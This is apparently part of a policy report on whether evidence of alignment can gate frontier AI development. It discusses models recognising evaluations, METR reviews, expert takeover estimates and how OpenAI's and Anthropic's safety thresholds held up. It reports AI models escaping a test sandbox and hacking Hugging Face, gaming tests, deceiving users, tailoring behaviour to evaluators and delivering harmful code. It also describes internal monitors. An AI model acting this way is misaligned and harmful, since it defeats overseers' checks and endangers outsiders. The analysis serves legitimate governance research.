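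Other tests have found far fewer signs that models recognise when they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned it. But companies show outsiders only part of their models' reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that models can recognise tests without mentioning them. It examined the internals of six models whose weights anyone can download and found that all six represented tests differently from real use. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't recognise one.

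Developers have tried several remedies:

- **Real conversations.** OpenAI researchers took records of real use, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. But the style of the model that wrote the original still shows. Li and colleagues could still detect its influence after replacing the last nine messages. They recommend conversations from the same family of models, which a developer may not have before release.
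- **Changes inside the model.** Researchers have found patterns of activity linked to recognising a test and have suppressed them, which changed how models behaved. Outsiders cannot do this without access to a model's internals, and the altered model is not quite the one that people will use.
- **Measuring the problem.** Li and colleagues want developers to publish a score for how recognisable each test is next to its result, so that readers can discount the result accordingly.

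None of this yet lets an official correct a result precisely. In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). UK AISI could not rule out that this was why Anthropic's newer models did so well in its simulated attacks.

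### METR's review and the life of a pass

The closest thing to a verdict on a frontier company's alignment came in October 2026, when METR's evaluators reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

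Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

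An official could reasonably have approved the models on this evidence, but the approval would not have lasted. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having hidden aims and, if it has them, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 in 10,000. If its successor is just as likely to have hidden aims but would then have a 1 in 5 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 2%, or 200 times as high. The risk could rise this much without anyone finding a new fault or any alignment test giving a different result.

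A pass that depends on a model's limited capabilities should therefore expire when newer models no longer have those limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and would remain so for future models within a stated scope. An official could end the pass when a new model fell outside that scope, but would need to find out promptly. The October review appeared 14 weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over a single check of each model at its public release.

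Better access does not remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, because it could have helped other developers, so other scientists could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

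### How far experts disagree

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, is quite positive about existing models. Hubinger would find it hard to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would reach after ideal reflection. He would expect researchers to succeed if they only had to train away faults that are easy to detect. He thinks alignment is hard because some faults will not be easy to detect, particularly in systems that people can no longer oversee.

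Leike, writing in January 2026, was more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that nobody knew in advance whether developers could greatly expand reinforcement learning without producing deceptive models that pursued goals of their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived people. But later models did much better in Anthropic's audits, so Leike concluded that the problem increasingly looked solvable.

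*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the gains have not kept up with the rising stakes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to seize control.

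Christiano is the most alarmed of the three about the near future. He defines an AI takeover as AI systems being in charge, with people about as able to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military (quoted in Wells (2026), *Driverless*). In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

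According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), the board member was influenced partly by the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems produced in about a month. He also thinks companies' security is too weak and their methods of assessing risk are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

The three disagree less than their tone suggests, because they are answering different questions. Hubinger addresses how hard the remaining problem is, Leike whether people can solve it, and Christiano whether a disaster will happen first. Alignment could be hard and solvable but still not be solved in time. Greenblatt's estimate shows how much depends on what people do. Transformer reports that he thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

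### What this means for a consensus condition

A condition that required scientific consensus would give a clear answer today. Hubinger, Leike and Christiano all think nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, so the official would refuse. The answer would become unclear once some experts thought the problem was solved and others did not.

The official would then need a rule for combining their views. Suppose nine of ten experts put the risk of a proposed system at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The median is 1%, but the average is 5.9%. If the limit were 2%, the official would approve the system using the median but refuse it using the average. In a vote, 90% of the experts would agree that the risk is below the limit, which most people would call a broad consensus. The right choice depends on whether the tenth expert has noticed something the others missed, which a vote cannot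 determine.

The choice of experts matters too. Hubinger and Leike work at Anthropic, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. People in such positions often know the most about the systems, but many work for companies that want approval. Cotra argues that outside scientists have different incentives, since they would suffer from a loss of control but gain much less from faster progress. They currently lack the information to take part effectively, so Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

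If a panel saw only company-approved summaries, its agreement would add little to the judgement of the people who wrote them. A consensus condition would be worth more if it required developers to publish the evidence first, although published details could also help rivals build more capable systems.

### The costs of the two errors

How good the test has to be depends on how the official weighs a false pass against a false fail. The table shows the largest share of unsafe systems that the test could pass while keeping the risk of catastrophe from an approved system within various limits. It uses the earlier example, in which 30% of candidates are safe and the test passes 95% of the safe ones, and assumes that any unsafe system would certainly cause a catastrophe.

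| Where the limit comes from | Highest acceptable risk | Share of unsafe systems the test may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues' example for a system in use | 0.1% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Lifland and colleagues' example of a monthly legal limit | 1% | 0.4%, or 1 in 240 |
| Bostrom's model, if the risk falls by 10% a year | 19% | 9%, or 1 in 11 |
| Yudkowsky's minimal bar | 50% | 41%, or 2 in 5 |
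| Bostrom's choice between launching now and never | 97% | All of them |

The test that passes 20% of unsafe systems is good enough for the last two limits but far too weak for the first two. Proving that a test meets the stricter limits would also be a huge task. By the 3 / *n* rule, researchers would have to try it on about 7,400 unsafe systems with no false passes to show that it meets the first limit, and on about 730 for the second. About 30 would be enough for Bostrom's 19%.

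Supporters of a full-solution condition fear a single false pass most, so they need a limit near the top of the table. They are also least able to check their test, because nobody can safely build an unsafe superintelligence to try it on. Supporters of a next-step condition can check theirs on misaligned models built to be nearly as capable as the next system. They can also accept more false passes while people could still recover from one, but they have to tighten the limit before recovery becomes impossible.

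People who would drop the test disagree about which error to fear more. Bostrom worries more about long delays, while Westover worries more about false passes but adds that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

People can partly control how much harm a false fail does. Gibbs reports that Christiano especially fears that the United States might decide going further is unsafe after important AI technology has already reached an adversary. Refusing a system would then mean stopping while the other country carried on. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly 6 to 12. If rivals could not steal the technology, the official could refuse a doubtful system later with much less harm.

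## How company safety thresholds have held up

No government has yet required evidence of alignment before allowing frontier training, but several AI companies have promised to stop their work if it becomes too dangerous. These promises are the closest existing test of a pass-fail condition. METR found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, while Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. Events in 2026 tested two of the eight policies, OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

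### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can write programs that exploit security flaws. Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* that two of the company's models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training had been able to use the agents' message board for months, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. The company had been monitoring the runs it thought riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

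OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had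 reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required this.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company said it would first do smaller runs to check its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment". It did not specify what evidence it wanted, how much would be enough or who would judge.

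The same statement contains a much more precise rule for stopping. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If a serious security breach looks likely, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule also names the teams that decide. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI published no comparable rule for ending the hold on its largest run.

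### How the hold ended

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after it disclosed the hold. It said on 1 September that it had put new safety and security requirements in place. In August the company had been waiting for evidence about how its models behave, but in September it mostly described better protection of its training environment. It mentioned stricter alignment thresholds without publishing them, and gave no results from the smaller runs.

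The alignment results OpenAI published were for Astra, but the large run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's researchers took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action Astra tried to take, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

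These are big improvements on the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, but they did not appear in every test. In UK AISI's later simulated scenarios, Astra tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. An official who approved the run on OpenAI's results alone would have had no warning of this.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company gave no release date beyond "soon" and promised fuller alignment results at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cybersecurity features. Astra models are now in public use.

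OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself decides whether they do. None of its three statements gives a figure that the model or the safeguards had to reach before the run could restart or Astra could go on sale. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI got the evidence it was waiting for or decided to go ahead with less.

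The threshold for stopping worked better. OpenAI had published a definition of Critical in advance, and when a model seemed to meet it, it interrupted valuable work at what it called "great cost". But even the promise to stop could be read in more than one way. In an August letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Sanders reminded OpenAI that it had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place, and asked it to pause AI development. OpenAI had paused only the work that fell short of its new rules.

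### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. A commenter on *We're not ready* pointed out that Anthropic had not set out how long a pause would last or what would end it, a gap that OpenAI's hold would expose three years later.

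Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since:

| Version | Promise to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept | Replaced fixed tests with an argument that a model is far from each threshold; added a threshold for AI research; tested every six months instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
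| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed, except in certain competitive situations | Added regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Noted that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No change | Let an oversight trust request outside reviews |
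| 3.3, May 2026 | No change | Revised a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No change | Revised the AI research threshold |

When it removed the promise, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also blamed "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

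Anthropic's old promise seems never to have forced a pause. The company introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable, then rewrote the policy before it had to meet the requirements for higher levels. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

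Even a capability threshold like this one is hard to define. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to cross it is for AI to help double the overall rate of AI progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. In July, Anthropic decided that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count, however much they contributed. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI kept it at the usual rate, the threshold would not be crossed, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

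In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both can be true because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained of being "gaslit" about the threshold.

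When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic no longer has to stop. It must get outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and it must delay only in some competitive situations. Anthropic's risk ratings do not oblige it to stop either. The policy does not specify a rating at which a release must wait, and in September Anthropic released a new model while raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment.

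Even after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that safety and security could keep up.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

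Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to. It argues that if only the careful companies stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

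OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had similar clauses. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it restarted training in August. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

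Such clauses make a shared limit fragile. Suppose five companies will each respect a limit only while the other four do, and each has an independent 10% chance of breaking it for its own reasons. The chance that the limit survives is about 59%. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than its rival would slow the decline in standards, but two companies could still lower theirs in turn, each in response to another company.

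Geoffrey Irving, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, rejects the assumption behind these clauses. He argues that the danger is now so great that a company should stop even if the others continue, and that doing so would make it easier for the others to stop too. In August, Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but he was much less confident than before that Irving was wrong.

### Bending or learning

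One reading of this history is that companies loosen safety thresholds when the thresholds start to constrain them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. The timing of the changes supports their view. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it brought ASL-3 safeguards into use, and it dropped its promise to pause when its models were approaching the next thresholds. If companies can loosen conditions as specific as these, they should have little trouble declaring that they have met one as vague as "alignment is solved".

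Companies may instead be revising their thresholds because they are learning. *We're not ready* made this argument in 2023, describing company policies as a first attempt that people could improve. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He thought that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should be stricter.

Some of the early criteria would have measured the wrong things. Anthropic originally required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but later decided that the ability level it had chosen did not justify them. The 2023 policy also had no threshold for speeding up AI research, which is now one of the company's main concerns. At OpenAI, a monitoring rule made permanent before July 2026 would have preserved the gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

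In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. A critic could say that Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled it, while Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well.

The most important requirement Anthropic removed was an obligation to stop if it failed its tests, while many of its additions concern what it must investigate, disclose or show to outsiders. Learning more about testing explains well why a company would replace its tests, but it explains less well why a company would remove the consequence of failing them. Anthropic attributed that removal as much to politics and competition as to anything it had learned about testing.

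The 2026 pauses are evidence against the most cynical view, since both companies gave up valuable time. But each company chose how long to pause. Requiring them to wait until alignment is fully solved might stop them for decades, and nothing either company has done suggests that it would keep a voluntary promise for that long.

### When someone else holds the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an appointed officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead, although the board and the oversight trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. The board can also change the policy. A government could separate these roles, so that a company applying to train a model could not judge its own application or change the standard. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be similar, with third parties deciding which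 developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

Some proposed arrangements fall short of government control. Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like that of employees or of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, but the company would still decide what those commitments were. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests a consortium of AI companies with a limited exemption from antitrust law. It would fund independent testing and enforce coordinated delays, so that no member had to stop alone.

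A law that bound every company in a country would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise, but only with respect to domestic rivals. A government could still relax the law because of foreign rivals, just as a company relaxes its policy, and a new government could repeal it after the next election. Karnofsky expected to support an American moratorium on larger training runs if it had broad public backing and was meant to last until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He would have opposed a badly enforced pause by executive order that the next administration was likely to cancel.

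A treaty is harder to loosen than a company policy because other countries have to agree, which also makes it harder to correct. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, while MIRI's draft treaty schedules a review only every three years. A treaty that had adopted Anthropic's original thresholds in 2023 might still require strict safeguards for abilities the company no longer considers dangerous enough to need them, and might not cover automated AI research.

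Governments could avoid some of this by putting the tests in an annex that technical staff can update. The treaty itself would fix who decides and make refusal the default when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's monitoring rule is similar in that the detectors can change, but staff must still stop a suspicious run unless they can clear it in time. Under such a treaty, countries that wanted to resume training would focus on weakening the tests in the annex, because that could end the halt without a change to the treaty.
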